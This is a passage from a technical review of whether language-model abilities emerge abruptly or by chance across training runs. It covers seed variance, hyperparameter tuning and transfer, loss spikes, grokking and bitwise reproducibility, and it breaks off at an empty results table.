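*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. If it explained them all, every jump would disappear under a suitable continuous score. Wei gives the example of converting English text into phonetic symbols, where the loss, which is a continuous score, bends sharply at one model size. On another task, several scores that give partial credit rise at the same model size as the strict score.

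*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a similar result for two exam benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, then began to improve. The Brier score is the weakest evidence of the three because it also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options, as the 2024 work on multiple choice found.

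Hu and colleagues found a different kind of exception on five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples. Their formula assumes that the negative logarithm of the success rate falls as a power law in model size, but on these five tasks, success rates rose faster and faster relative to the formula. They proved that this acceleration cannot come from a task needing several steps. If each step follows the formula, easy steps improve the overall success rate quickly at first, and then the slowest step limits it, so progress relative to the formula slows down.

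They suggest instead that a model may contain several circuits for the same task, and that a circuit which starts out worse but improves faster eventually takes over. This explanation fitted their curves better, but each task had only 20 questions, and they call their own check of the idea superficial.

The most direct test is a task with a one-token answer, since p^K is then just p. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, ran this test on Pythia models of 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model saw a string of text followed by the same string without its last token, and had to supply that token. In successful runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints.

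This is not quite conclusive, because a probability can grow from one in a million to one in a thousand and still look like zero on a graph. But they also trained a small transformer on an artificial task in which each output bit depended on 3 of 16 input bits. The loss itself stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly as the model learned one output bit after another. The two clusters of runs that Zhao and colleagues found also still appeared when performance was measured with a continuous score.

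These jumps show that learning can be abrupt even when performance is scored on a smooth scale. They happen during the training of small models, so they are not direct evidence of a threshold in model size. Baherwani and colleagues also found that a single model learned different examples of the same task at different points in training. Its average performance over many examples would therefore rise more gradually than its performance on any one of them, much as the quantization model predicts.

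## The view that each training run is a random draw

Most of the curves in this debate include only one model at each size, so they don't show how a second model of the same size would have scored. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models at each size and found that some learned a skill while others, identical except for the random seed, did not. This is the main evidence for their view that greater scale gradually raises the odds of learning a skill.

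### Two hundred attempts at addition

The main experiment used small transformers and a modified form of addition. Each digit carries a label for its position, and the model writes the answer backwards, because earlier researchers had found that this helps transformers handle longer numbers. The sum 34 + 28 becomes "a0 3 a1 4 + a0 2 a1 8", and the right answer is "a1 2 a0 6". The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. A model whose method works only for the lengths in its training data will fail this test, even if it adds shorter numbers well.

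Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models at each size. One series varied the number of layers from 1 to 12. The other varied the number of attention heads per layer, also from 1 to 12. (Attention heads are the parts of a layer that fetch information from other tokens.)

At the smallest sizes, every model failed. Once the models had 3 layers in the first series, or 2 heads per layer in the second, a separate cluster of high-scoring models suddenly appeared. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if the model got more than 20% of the 40-digit sums exactly right. From that size on, the share of successful runs and their average score both rose gradually. The most common score, however, stayed very low over several sizes and then rose sharply.

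These results still show a threshold, which Zhao and colleagues call the minimum capacity for the task. It was clearest in a second experiment, on counting. Models with only one layer never learned to count past their training lengths, whatever their width, even though they counted almost perfectly within those lengths. But Zhao and colleagues found that the threshold is well below the size at which most runs succeed. If one run in ten succeeds at the smallest capable size, nine out of ten experimenters who train a single model of that size will conclude that the size is too small.

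### From gradual odds to a sudden jump

The argument can be put in one formula. Suppose that a fraction q of runs succeed, that successful runs score s on average and that failed runs score f. Out of 100 runs, 100q contribute s each and the other 100(1 − q) contribute f each. Dividing the total by 100 gives

mean = q·s + (1 − q)·f

In the table below, s is 0.8, f is 0, and q rises in even steps as the models get larger. The last column is for an experimenter who trains five models at each size and reports the median score.

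| Chance of success, q | Mean of many runs | Most common score | Chance that the middle score of five is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 | 6% |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0 | 16% |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 and 0.8 tie | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.8 | 68% |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 84% |

The mean rises by 0.08 in each row, although every individual run scores either 0 or 0.8. The most common score jumps from 0 to 0.8 when q passes 0.5. A graph of one run at each size must also jump somewhere if it rises at all. Training five models at each size and reporting the median score makes the jump sharper. To see the gradual change, the experimenter would need to plot the mean or the share of successes over many runs. With ten runs and a true q of 0.5, the measured share would typically be off by about 0.16.

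The formula also shows how a larger model can do worse on average. Suppose q falls from 0.6 to 0.4 while s rises from 0.7 to 0.9. The mean drops from 0.42 to 0.36 even though the successful models have improved. Something like this happened in the counting experiment, where Zhao and colleagues trained 250 models per size on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. As they widened the models, the average score fell and then recovered. The average among successful runs (those scoring above 50%) rose throughout, so the dip came entirely from a lower probability of success. This could explain why large language models' scores on some tests fall before they rise, but nobody has trained enough large models to check.

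An earlier paper by the same group, *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Saphra and Kakade, 2024), reported that depth affects the odds of success, whereas width affects how well the successful models do. But in the counting experiment, width clearly affected the odds too.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate their view with two seeds from the counting task. For seed 93 the score jumps as models get larger, and for seed 205 it rises almost in a straight line. These were the two most extreme of 250 seeds, so the contrast is less surprising than it looks. The same seed number also gives unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes, as they note, so each seed's curve is a series of separate draws.

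### Checking that there are two clusters

Exact-match scoring alone could create the clusters, just as it can create jumps. Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the models on a continuous measure. They took the loss on the worst token of each answer and averaged it over all the test questions. They chose the worst token because errors are rare, and an average over all the tokens in an answer would nearly hide them. If 39 tokens have a loss of 0.01 and one has a loss of 5, the average is only 0.13.

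On the addition task, model sizes whose runs formed two clusters under exact match still had two under this score. The pattern was less clear on the counting task, where the failed runs were spread thinly over a wide range of losses.

Even so, a histogram of 200 scores can have two humps by accident. The usual check is the dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan (1985) introduced in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*. The test takes the curve showing the share of runs that score at or below each value, finds the single-peaked distribution whose curve is closest, and measures the largest gap between the two curves. If half the runs score exactly 0 and half exactly 0.8, the gap is 0.25, the largest possible. If only a tenth score 0.8 and the rest score 0, the gap is 0.05, so the test can easily miss a small second cluster.

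The test turns the gap into a probability by comparing it with gaps in random samples from a flat distribution. Hartigan and Hartigan chose this distribution because, in large samples, it is the single-peaked shape most likely to produce a big gap by chance.

A significant result means at least two peaks, so there could be three or more, as the documentation in CRAN's *Package {diptest}* explains. The test can also miss real clusters. In simulations for *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions*, two bell-shaped clusters of equal size had to be about 2.4 standard deviations apart before the test detected them, even with 31,000 data points. *Good things peak in pairs*, a note on a rival measure, recommends inspecting the distribution by eye when the two measures disagree. In the addition experiment, the runs gathered near opposite ends of the scale and stayed in two clusters under the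 continuous score, so the clusters are unlikely to be an accident of one histogram.

### Relearning a multiple-choice exam

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with finished models from Qwen2.5, an open family. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of English news and practice questions for the MMLU exam. For each mixture they trained 20 copies, each with different random weights, as substitutes for separate training runs from scratch.

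With 5% practice questions in the mixture, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to zero. With 10%, they split into two clusters, one still failing and the other scoring at or above the 25% expected by chance. With more than 20%, every copy beat chance. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently beat chance with only 10% practice questions. More data on the task and a larger model therefore had much the same effect of raising the odds of success.

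The failing models scored worse than a guesser because they did not answer with a valid option. The two clusters therefore partly reflect whether a model relearned the answer format, and provide little evidence about which models know more chemistry or law. Zhao and colleagues would not regard this as a flaw, because they cite earlier work that also attributes the original MMLU jump to the format. If that explanation is right, the skill that depends on luck here is rather shallow, and a developer could probably teach it with a few more examples.

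The smaller model trained for two passes through the data and the larger one for five, which Zhao and colleagues say was needed for the models to converge. Some of the larger model's reliability may therefore come from the longer training rather than its size.

### Attention patterns as the bottleneck

None of this explains why a network either learns a skill or misses it. Baherwani and colleagues looked for the cause in attention. For each token, an attention head spreads a fixed amount of weight over that token and the ones before it, and how it divides that weight determines where it gets its information. To continue a repeated string of numbers, for instance, the network needs a head that puts its weight on the right place in the first copy.

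The experiments used Pythia models of 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size and checkpoints saved throughout training. A model counted as having learned a task once the correct token became its most probable next token. On the repetition task, some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Ten successes out of ten at each size are still compatible with a true success rate of around 75%. The successful models learned the task at very different points in training, and larger ones learned it earlier on average. Results were similar for continuing a numbered list and for working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

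The next experiment tested whether attention was the cause:

1. Find the first checkpoint that solves the task, and the checkpoint just before it.
2. Run the later model on the question and record where each head puts its weight.
3. Run the earlier model on the same question, but force one head to use the later model's pattern.
4. Repeat for every head, and rank the heads by how much each one raises the probability of the right answer.
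5. Force the best heads, up to 16 of them, to use the later patterns all at once.

This recovered most of the improvement between the two checkpoints. In the repetition task, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to copy. In the task with two people, one head put most of its weight on "John" before the change and on the correct name, "Mary", afterwards.

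The earlier model evidently already had nearly everything else it needed. This is good causal evidence, although Baherwani and colleagues picked the heads by their effect on the answer they were trying to improve. It also doesn't explain why a head developed its pattern when it did.

The researchers used an artificial task called a sparse linear map for this, because they knew the correct pattern in advance. Each output bit depends on a few of the input bits, and the model has to discover which ones. Models trained with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the correct input bits, the long plateaus in the loss disappeared and the models learned the task almost at once. With 8 relevant bits out of 16, a normal model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a nudged one learned the task in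 under 1,000.

The task was hardest when about half of the input bits mattered. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a blog post accompanying the paper, explains this by the number of patterns the model has to search. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose 8. There is only one way to choose all 16, and the models learned that version easily. There are about 601 million ways to choose 16 bits out of 32, and no model learned that version.

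The post compares attention heads to lottery tickets. If each head had an independent chance p of finding the right pattern, a model with H heads would succeed with probability

q = 1 − (1 − p)^H

With p at 5%, that gives 34% for 8 heads, 56% for 16 and 81% for 32. So q rises gradually, as the random-draw view requires, even though each head either finds the pattern or doesn't. The formula oversimplifies, since heads in a real network train together and most of the Pythia tasks needed several of them. But adding heads did help in the experiments, and a model with 128 tiny heads still learned the linear map quickly.

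Models with 8 or 12 layers failed at a linear map that a one-layer model reliably learned, perhaps because stacking attention layers makes a single precise pattern harder to express. Two transformers with the same number of parameters could therefore have very different chances of learning the same skill.

Attention heads can also produce a real threshold. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, trained small BERT models, which fill in missing words, on datasets of different sizes. Heads that track grammatical relations appeared sharply within a certain range of dataset sizes. Each point on the curve is an average of five runs, so the curve should have risen slowly if the odds of success had.

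In a simplified model of attention, Catteau and colleagues derived the exact ratio of training examples to dimensions at which heads begin to specialise. The derivation relies on an assumption from statistical physics that they have not proved for this case, though their simulations agree with it. The result describes the best solution the data can support, which a particular run may never find. This fits well with the minimum capacity in the addition experiment. No seed succeeds below a certain amount of data or model size, and the seed affects the outcome above it.

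### Partial restarts and larger models

Zhao and colleagues' Qwen experiment is their closest to a modern language model, but its runs are not fully independent because all the copies share the same trained lower layers. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) shows that shared trained weights can make runs turn out alike. In its experiments, a network kept its trained body, received new random embeddings (the weights that represent each token) and was trained again with three seeds. Induction heads, which copy repeated sequences, ended up in nearly the same places each time. When the body was also random, the three seeds had no induction heads in common.

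The Qwen copies still split into two groups, even though their shared layers should make them more alike than full pretraining runs would be. But the experiment can't show how often a full run would miss the skill.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) avoids this weakness with 278 pretraining runs that differ only in their seed. The runs reached similar pretraining losses, and after fine-tuning on a new task, most did well on examples like those in the fine-tuning data, with a median accuracy of 0.89. On a different kind of example, 216 runs did no better than chance and only three scored 0.40 or more. Repeating the fine-tuning with 14 different seeds changed little, except for runs near the boundary between success and failure, which suggests that the differences came mostly from pretraining.

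These results support a random draw better than they support two clusters. Most of the models seem to fail, while a few are spread across a range of better scores, and the researchers chose the cutoffs between the groups. The formula for the mean would still hold, but what counts as "success" would depend partly on the chosen cutoff.

The models in nearly all of this work are small. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that theirs have fewer than a billion parameters and that the tasks are elementary. Larger models can look much more consistent across seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over a set of tests. But an average can hide large differences on individual tests. If one model gained 10 points on one of 20 tests, its average would rise by only half a point.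 On a separate grammar benchmark, the same three seeds differed by up to 1.6 points.

Defenders of the random-draw view can also reply that training runs should give consistent results for any skill a model is large enough to learn reliably. All ten of the 410-million-parameter Pythia models, for example, could repeat a string. Luck should show up in skills that are only just within a model's reach, and for the largest models those are the skills developers most want to predict. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the view hard to test for those skills, because somebody would have to train a frontier model several times and compare the results skill by skill.

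Some runs may also fail because training itself went wrong. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight seeds of one small language model, of which five converged and three did not. The three failures had perplexities (the exponential of the loss) of 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, against 19.0 to 19.7 for the others. They seem to fit this explanation because they were worse at predicting text in general, rather than missing one skill while matching the others on loss.

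Problems of that kind may be fixable. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) describes small models that learn partly by imitating a larger one. Five seeds of one recipe scored 31.5%, 48.7%, 62.2%, 81.1% and 82.0%. The paper calls this bimodal, but five scores this spread out could easily come from a single wide cluster. When the researchers delayed the start of the imitation, scores varied much less between seeds, and all four seeds they tried scored between 79.3% and 85.6%.

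## The view that careful tuning removes most of the sensitivity

Bad settings cause some erratic results. For example, the scores of the imitation-trained models varied much less once the researchers delayed the imitation. Lourie and colleagues argue that poor tuning distorts much of the research on small models.

### A scaling law that needs 256 tries

Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters on educational web pages. They set seven hyperparameters by random search, drawing each value at random from a wide range. The learning rate, for example, could be anything from 0.00001 to 0.1. They tried more than 800 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at each of the next two and 64 at the largest.

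A scaling law describes the best loss that each model size can reach, so fitting one requires a nearly perfect run at every size. One study fitted its law to models of up to 34 million parameters and tested it on larger ones. With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the points were too noisy for a reliable fit. A clear but imprecise law appeared at 64, and an accurate one only at 256.

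The full search gave a law that predicted the best loss at 268 million parameters with a typical error of about 0.004 bits per character. This unit is the loss converted to a scale that does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens. Predictions for other good configurations at that size were less precise, and even the best formula tried was typically off by about 0.08.

Other choices mattered less for whether a scaling law was visible. All six ways of counting a model's parameters gave a reasonable law. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the squared error of the extrapolation by 98%, but a rough law was visible without this step.

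Small tuning mistakes matter because extrapolation magnifies them. In a simplified case, the irreducible loss E is known and the fit uses four model sizes, doubling from 4 million to 34 million parameters. If poor tuning leaves the rest of the loss 1% too high at 34 million, the formula in the paper's appendix overpredicts it by 1.6% at 268 million and 3.1% at 8.6 billion. In practice E must also be estimated, and estimates of it varied widely even with 128 runs per size.

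Such a large search takes less compute than the number of runs suggests. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

### The shape of the loss near the best settings

Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, had already found that the loss has a simple shape near its best point, which they call a noisy quadratic:

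loss ≈ best loss + curvature × (distance from the best settings)² + noise

The noise is the effect of the random seed. For a setting such as the learning rate, distance is the number of doublings from its best value. If a learning rate twice the best value adds 0.01 to the loss, one four times the best value adds 0.04.

With several settings, the loss curves steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. If raising the batch size cancels the effect of raising the learning rate, for instance, the two settings act as one. The effective number of hyperparameters, γ, counts the directions that still matter, and it determines how rare good configurations are. Configurations within d of the best loss fill a region whose radius is proportional to √d, so its volume in γ directions is proportional to d^(γ/2). Suppose that losses in the simple region run from a at best to b at worst. Ignoring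 noise, the share of these configurations with a loss of y or lower is

share = ((y − a)/(b − a))^(γ/2)

With one effective hyperparameter (γ = 1), a random configuration has a 10% chance of landing in the best hundredth of that range. The chance falls to 1% with two and 0.1% with three. Lourie and colleagues calculate that 14 random runs with one effective hyperparameter get about as close to the best loss as 100 runs with two or 858 with three.

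The 2025 paper tested the formula with 1,024 configurations on each of three tasks. The simple region covered 44% of them for pretraining a small language model, 57% for fine-tuning a text classifier and 34% for training an image classifier. The researchers also picked eight configurations of the image classifier, from poor to excellent, and retrained each 128 times. For every configuration except the worst, the error rates formed a single bell curve, unlike the two clusters in the addition experiment. But an error rate averaged over many kinds of image could easily hide a run's failure to learn one skill.

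In the 2026 experiments, γ fell towards 1 as models grew, but the fitting procedure did not allow values below 1, so the estimate may simply have reached that limit. All the runs used the same seeds, so they provide little evidence about how much the results depend on the seed.

### How much of the sensitivity disappears

The share of configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. If a share f of configurations is good, k random trials all miss with probability (1 − f)^k. A 95% chance of at least one success therefore requires

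k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f)

which is 37 trials for the smaller model and 10 for the larger one. This is a real saving, but a developer who could afford only one run and picked the settings at random would still miss 72% of the time.

The tolerance is also wide. At roughly four characters per token, 0.1 bits per character is about 0.28 nats per token, the unit used in the scaling law from the first section. According to that law, a model with 134 million parameters at the edge of the tolerance would perform like a well-tuned one trained with about a third of the compute.

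Part of the improvement may come from the falling loss. If a given mistake always raises the reducible loss (the part above E) by the same percentage, it adds less loss in absolute terms as models improve. From 4 million to 134 million parameters, model size and training text both grow 32-fold, and the refitted exponents imply that the reducible loss falls to a little under 30% of its starting value. With γ fixed at 2, this alone would raise the share of near-best configurations from 7.9% to about 27%.

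That calculation is rough, since it uses exponents from other data, but it comes close to the observed 28.1%. Lourie and colleagues' own attempts to model the loss also suggest a fixed percentage penalty. A formula with a fixed penalty predicted the loss of larger models fairly well, and letting the penalty vary with size made the predictions slightly worse, although they warn that the ranking of their formulas was unstable. If the percentage is fixed, a given mistake wastes the same fraction of compute at every size.

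The placement of a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep signals at a steady size, also matters. The original design put them after each block's main computation, while most current designs put them before it. With the original placement, many runs still clustered at a noticeably worse loss at 134 million parameters, so tuning had become only slightly easier.

All of this evidence concerns loss. Lourie and colleagues only assume that capability follows from loss, so they have not shown that tuning removes jumps in individual skills.

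### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Developers can't run hundreds of trials on a frontier model, so they tune small models and convert the settings for the large one. The best learning rate usually changes with a network's width, because each unit in a hidden layer adds up signals from every unit in the previous layer. If the width doubles and each weight changes by as much as before, the total can change by twice as much.

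The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, corrects for this by making the hidden layers' learning rate inversely proportional to width. If a rate of 0.01 works best at a width of 256, the hidden layers of a network 4,096 wide would use 0.000625. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains that the aim is to keep each update the same size relative to the weights, so that a rate found on a narrow model, once scaled, also suits a wide one.

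μP works better than its theory predicts. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, point out that the derivation assumes a fixed dataset and a width much larger than the number of training steps, and neither assumption holds in practice. They identified four differences between μP and a standard setup and tested all 16 combinations. Nearly all of the benefit came from the learning rate of the embedding layer, which looks up a list of numbers for each token. This layer doesn't sum over the width, so its learning rate doesn't need to shrink as the model gets wider. Raising this rate made the standard setup about as good as μP, and lowering it in μP made training unstable again.

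Conversion is less reliable when something other than width changes. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether settings carry over to deeper networks. It also found no transfer in an existing design called nGPT, but nearly perfect transfer in a version with new scaling rules. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) shows that the best settings for a short run are not the best for a longer one. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that μP helps mainly early in training unless developers also adjust weight decay.

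A formula from *K2-Horizon* helps explain why the length of training matters. Weight decay gradually erases the effect of old updates, over a period that lasts roughly this fraction of the run:

τ = 1/(learning rate × weight decay × number of steps)

For the 7-billion-parameter model, this is 1/(0.0003 × 0.06 × 1,100,000), or about 5% of training. Doubling the number of steps with the same settings would halve it to about 2.5%.

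The main alternative to μP is to measure the best settings at several model sizes and fit a formula. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes one such formula, the Step Law, which gives the best learning rate and batch size as power laws in the numbers of parameters and tokens. In small experiments, the K2 Team found that the best learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of active parameters, so quadrupling the active parameters roughly halved it. The last column below applies this rule to the smallest model's learning rate.

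| Model | Active parameters | Peak learning rate used | Rate implied by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.88 billion | 0.00080 | 0.00080 |
| 3.7B | 3.8 billion | 0.00040 | 0.00039 |
| 36B mixture of experts | 4.7 billion | 0.00040 | 0.00035 |
| 7B | 6.9 billion | 0.00030 | 0.00028 |
| 375B mixture of experts | 23.6 billion | 0.00014 | 0.00015 |
| 32B | 32.2 billion | 0.00015 | 0.00013 |

The match shows only that the team followed its rule. Without trials at full size, nobody knows whether a different rate would have been better for the largest model. The evidence on batch size was weaker. In tests on three small models, halving the batch size lowered the loss on held-out text by 1.1% and 0.4% for two models and raised it by 0.1% for the third, though the training loss fell by more. The team halved the planned batch size for the 375-billion-parameter model based on these tests.

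Still, the loss curves of the four K2-Horizon models trained on the same corpus nearly coincided once the team divided each curve by its final value, even though the models ranged from 3.7 billion to 36 billion parameters. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) had reported the same effect in smaller experiments. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), from the chip company Cerebras, found that it occurs when the settings are optimal for the amount of data, and that a departure from the shared curve can reveal a numerical fault early. This effect is the best evidence for the tuning view at realistic sizes.

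### Where a small change can ruin a run

A learning rate that is slightly too high can be much worse than one that is slightly too low. The simplest example is a loss with a single valley of curvature h, where each training step multiplies the distance from the bottom by (1 − learning rate × h). If h is 10, a learning rate of 0.19 gives a factor of −0.9, which shrinks the distance to 0.003% of its starting value after 100 steps. A learning rate of 0.21 gives a factor of −1.1, and the distance grows almost 14,000-fold over the same number of steps. Kalra and Barkeshli see a similar asymmetry in language models, where the loss worsens gradually below the best learning rate but climbs sharply above it as training becomes unstable.

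Large runs also have loss spikes, sudden jumps from which the loss may not recover. The K2 Team rolled back the pretraining of its largest model 40 times. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. When the team resumed from the previous checkpoint, the loss spiked again at almost the same step in five of the six attempts that got that far. Training got past this point only after the team restarted from 3,500 steps earlier, and more spikes followed a few hundred steps later.

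These spikes did not fade with scale, and the largest model needed the most rollbacks per step. The 7-billion and 32-billion models were trained on the same text in the same order with the same learning-rate rule, but one needed 43 rollbacks and the other 13. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists several possible causes of the spikes and concludes that nobody yet knows which of them operates in large runs.

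In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) traced one kind of failure to rounding. They trained models with 404 million parameters on about twelve times the usual amount of text. Two runs with different learning rates had nearly identical losses for most of training, but then the loss in the higher-rate run began to rise and never recovered. A shorter test would have shown almost no difference between the two settings.

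The problem begins in the last layer, which gives every possible next token a score. Over a long run, the standard optimiser can push all of these scores up or down together. Only the differences between scores affect the prediction, so this would be harmless in exact arithmetic. But the 16-bit numbers common in training are less precise at larger values. Scores of 2.1 and 2.2 remain distinct, while 100.1 and 100.2 both round to 100.

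Chen and colleagues tested this explanation on smaller models by changing only the precision of the last layer. The run with the lowest precision failed first, one with mixed precision failed later, and one with 32-bit numbers stayed stable. Using a simpler optimiser on that layer also prevented the failure. This partly supports the tuning view, since a better training setup removed the problem, but a normal hyperparameter search would not cover numerical precision.

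The border between successful and failed training can be irregular even at very fine scales. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) repeatedly trained a network only 16 units wide, varying the learning rates of its two layers, and mapped which pairs of rates worked. He kept finding new detail as he magnified the border by more than ten orders of magnitude. Near such a border, changing the tenth digit of a learning rate can make a successful training run fail.

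*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) reports similar borders for the type of transformer used in language models. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) produced fractal borders by adding a ripple to a simple loss function, so the cause need not be complicated.

This does not contradict the noisy quadratic, which describes only configurations better than some cutoff. The loss can be smooth around the best settings and chaotic at the edge of instability. Sohl-Dickstein notes that the best settings usually lie close to that edge. A developer can stay clear of it by choosing a slightly lower learning rate, which raises the loss slightly. But converting settings from a small model always involves some error, and an error in the wrong direction could make a large run unstable.

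### Skills that arrive long after the training data is learned

Weight decay and the amount of data can also determine when a model learns a skill. In 2022, Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On one task, the network got nearly all of its training examples right within about a thousand steps but needed close to a million steps to do as well on new examples. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking". Weight decay allowed the networks to generalise from fewer examples, while smaller training sets made the delay much longer.

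Someone who stopped that run after 100,000 steps would have concluded that the recipe could not produce the skill. Training length is therefore another setting that can decide whether a capability appears, and stopping early can also limit harmful behavior learned in fine-tuning. Grokking partly fits the tuning view, because a better choice of weight decay can remove much of the delay. But it makes sense to keep tuning or training for a skill only if the developer knows it is still to come.

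It is unclear how often this happens in large language models. The arithmetic networks were trained repeatedly on the same few thousand examples, whereas most pretraining text appears only once or a few times, so a language model has less opportunity to memorise it long before learning the general rule.

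## How far two runs of the same recipe differ

Even a perfectly tuned recipe produces a different model each time a developer runs it. How much this matters depends on what counts as the same result. The strictest standard requires the two runs to produce identical weights, down to the last bit. A much looser standard requires only equal average scores on a set of tests. An intermediate standard requires the models to behave the same way in each case, getting the same questions right and refusing the same requests. Two models that each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly have equal averages, but they may have as few as 20 correct answers in common.

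### Identical weights

Runs with the same seed can still end with different weights because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. On a graphics processor (GPU), the order depends on the hardware and sometimes on timing.

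In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) distinguish determinism, which means getting the same result every time on one machine, from reproducibility, which means getting the same bits on different hardware. Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode, but that doesn't make different kinds of chip produce the same bits. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Some replace extremely small numbers with zero. The same seed can produce different random numbers on different processors, and changing the number of GPUs can change the order of the training data.

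Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn fixed each of these and trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can replay any single training step on an ordinary computer and compare the result, bit for bit, with the published run. Replaying the whole run on one machine would take too long, so they propose that many volunteers each check a few steps. The aim is to prove that a developer used only the declared data and recipe.

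This kind of control makes training slower. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), Intel warns that one of the settings its mathematics library needs to produce identical results can more than halve the library's speed. Large developers can still achieve this control, as DeepSeek did for its V4 models.

An exact replay helps with auditing and finding faults, but it only reproduces the same model. To learn how much of a model's behavior is due to chance, a developer needs a second run that can turn out differently.

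### How a rounding error grows

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how much a tiny disturbance matters at different points in training. They trained a small image classifier partway, copied it and slightly changed the copy's weights. They then finished training both networks on the same examples in the same order, with all other randomness removed.

To compare the finished networks, the researchers blended the two sets of weights in different proportions and measured the loss of each blend. If both networks have a loss of 0.1 but a half-and-half blend has a loss of 1.5, there is a barrier of 1.4 between them, and the two runs have reached separate solutions.

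Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to create a barrier. The same small disturbances had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large disturbances, about a tenth the size of the starting weights, had any effect.

Two networks can do the same computation with their neurons in a different order, so comparing their weights directly can overstate how much the networks differ. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible. The barriers did not shrink, which suggests that the networks computed their answers differently, although a better matching method might have found a closer fit.

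Training was less sensitive when the learning rate rose more slowly at the start, when batches were larger, and when the network was wide with few layers. Weight decay and Adam, an optimiser common in language-model training, made it more sensitive. No tested combination removed this sensitivity at the start of training.

Pretrained networks were far more stable during fine-tuning. But on some tasks, language models pretrained for longer were more easily disturbed.

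Rounding alone can make identical training runs of a language model diverge. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a 1-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with the same code, data order and starting weights. After one step, nearly all of the weight matrices and vectors differed between copies, by about 2.5 parts in a million overall. By step 100, the difference had grown to about 2%, whether the copies ran on the same machine or on different ones.

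They also repeated a published run from its own seed for all 69,369 steps. Measured relative to the size of the weights, the repeat ended 1.34 away from the original, compared with 1.42 for a run with a different seed. Two unrelated sets of weights of equal size would be about √2, or 1.41, apart, so sharing a seed made the final weights only slightly more similar.

The losses, however, were almost the same. After step 10,000, the two full reruns stayed within 0.011 of the average held-out loss of three published runs, which themselves differed from that average by up to 0.008. Publishing a seed therefore doesn't make a run repeatable unless the developer also controls the arithmetic, but a rerun that ends with different weights can still produce an equally good model.

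### Average scores

The best evidence on average scores at a realistic model size comes from Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the seed for the starting weights. The table shows some of their results in percentage points, with the standard deviation averaged over 21 checkpoints. The last column is the gap that two runs of the same recipe would exceed by chance 5% of the time, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

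| Test | Questions | Score from guessing | Average score | Standard deviation between runs | Gap exceeded by 5% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
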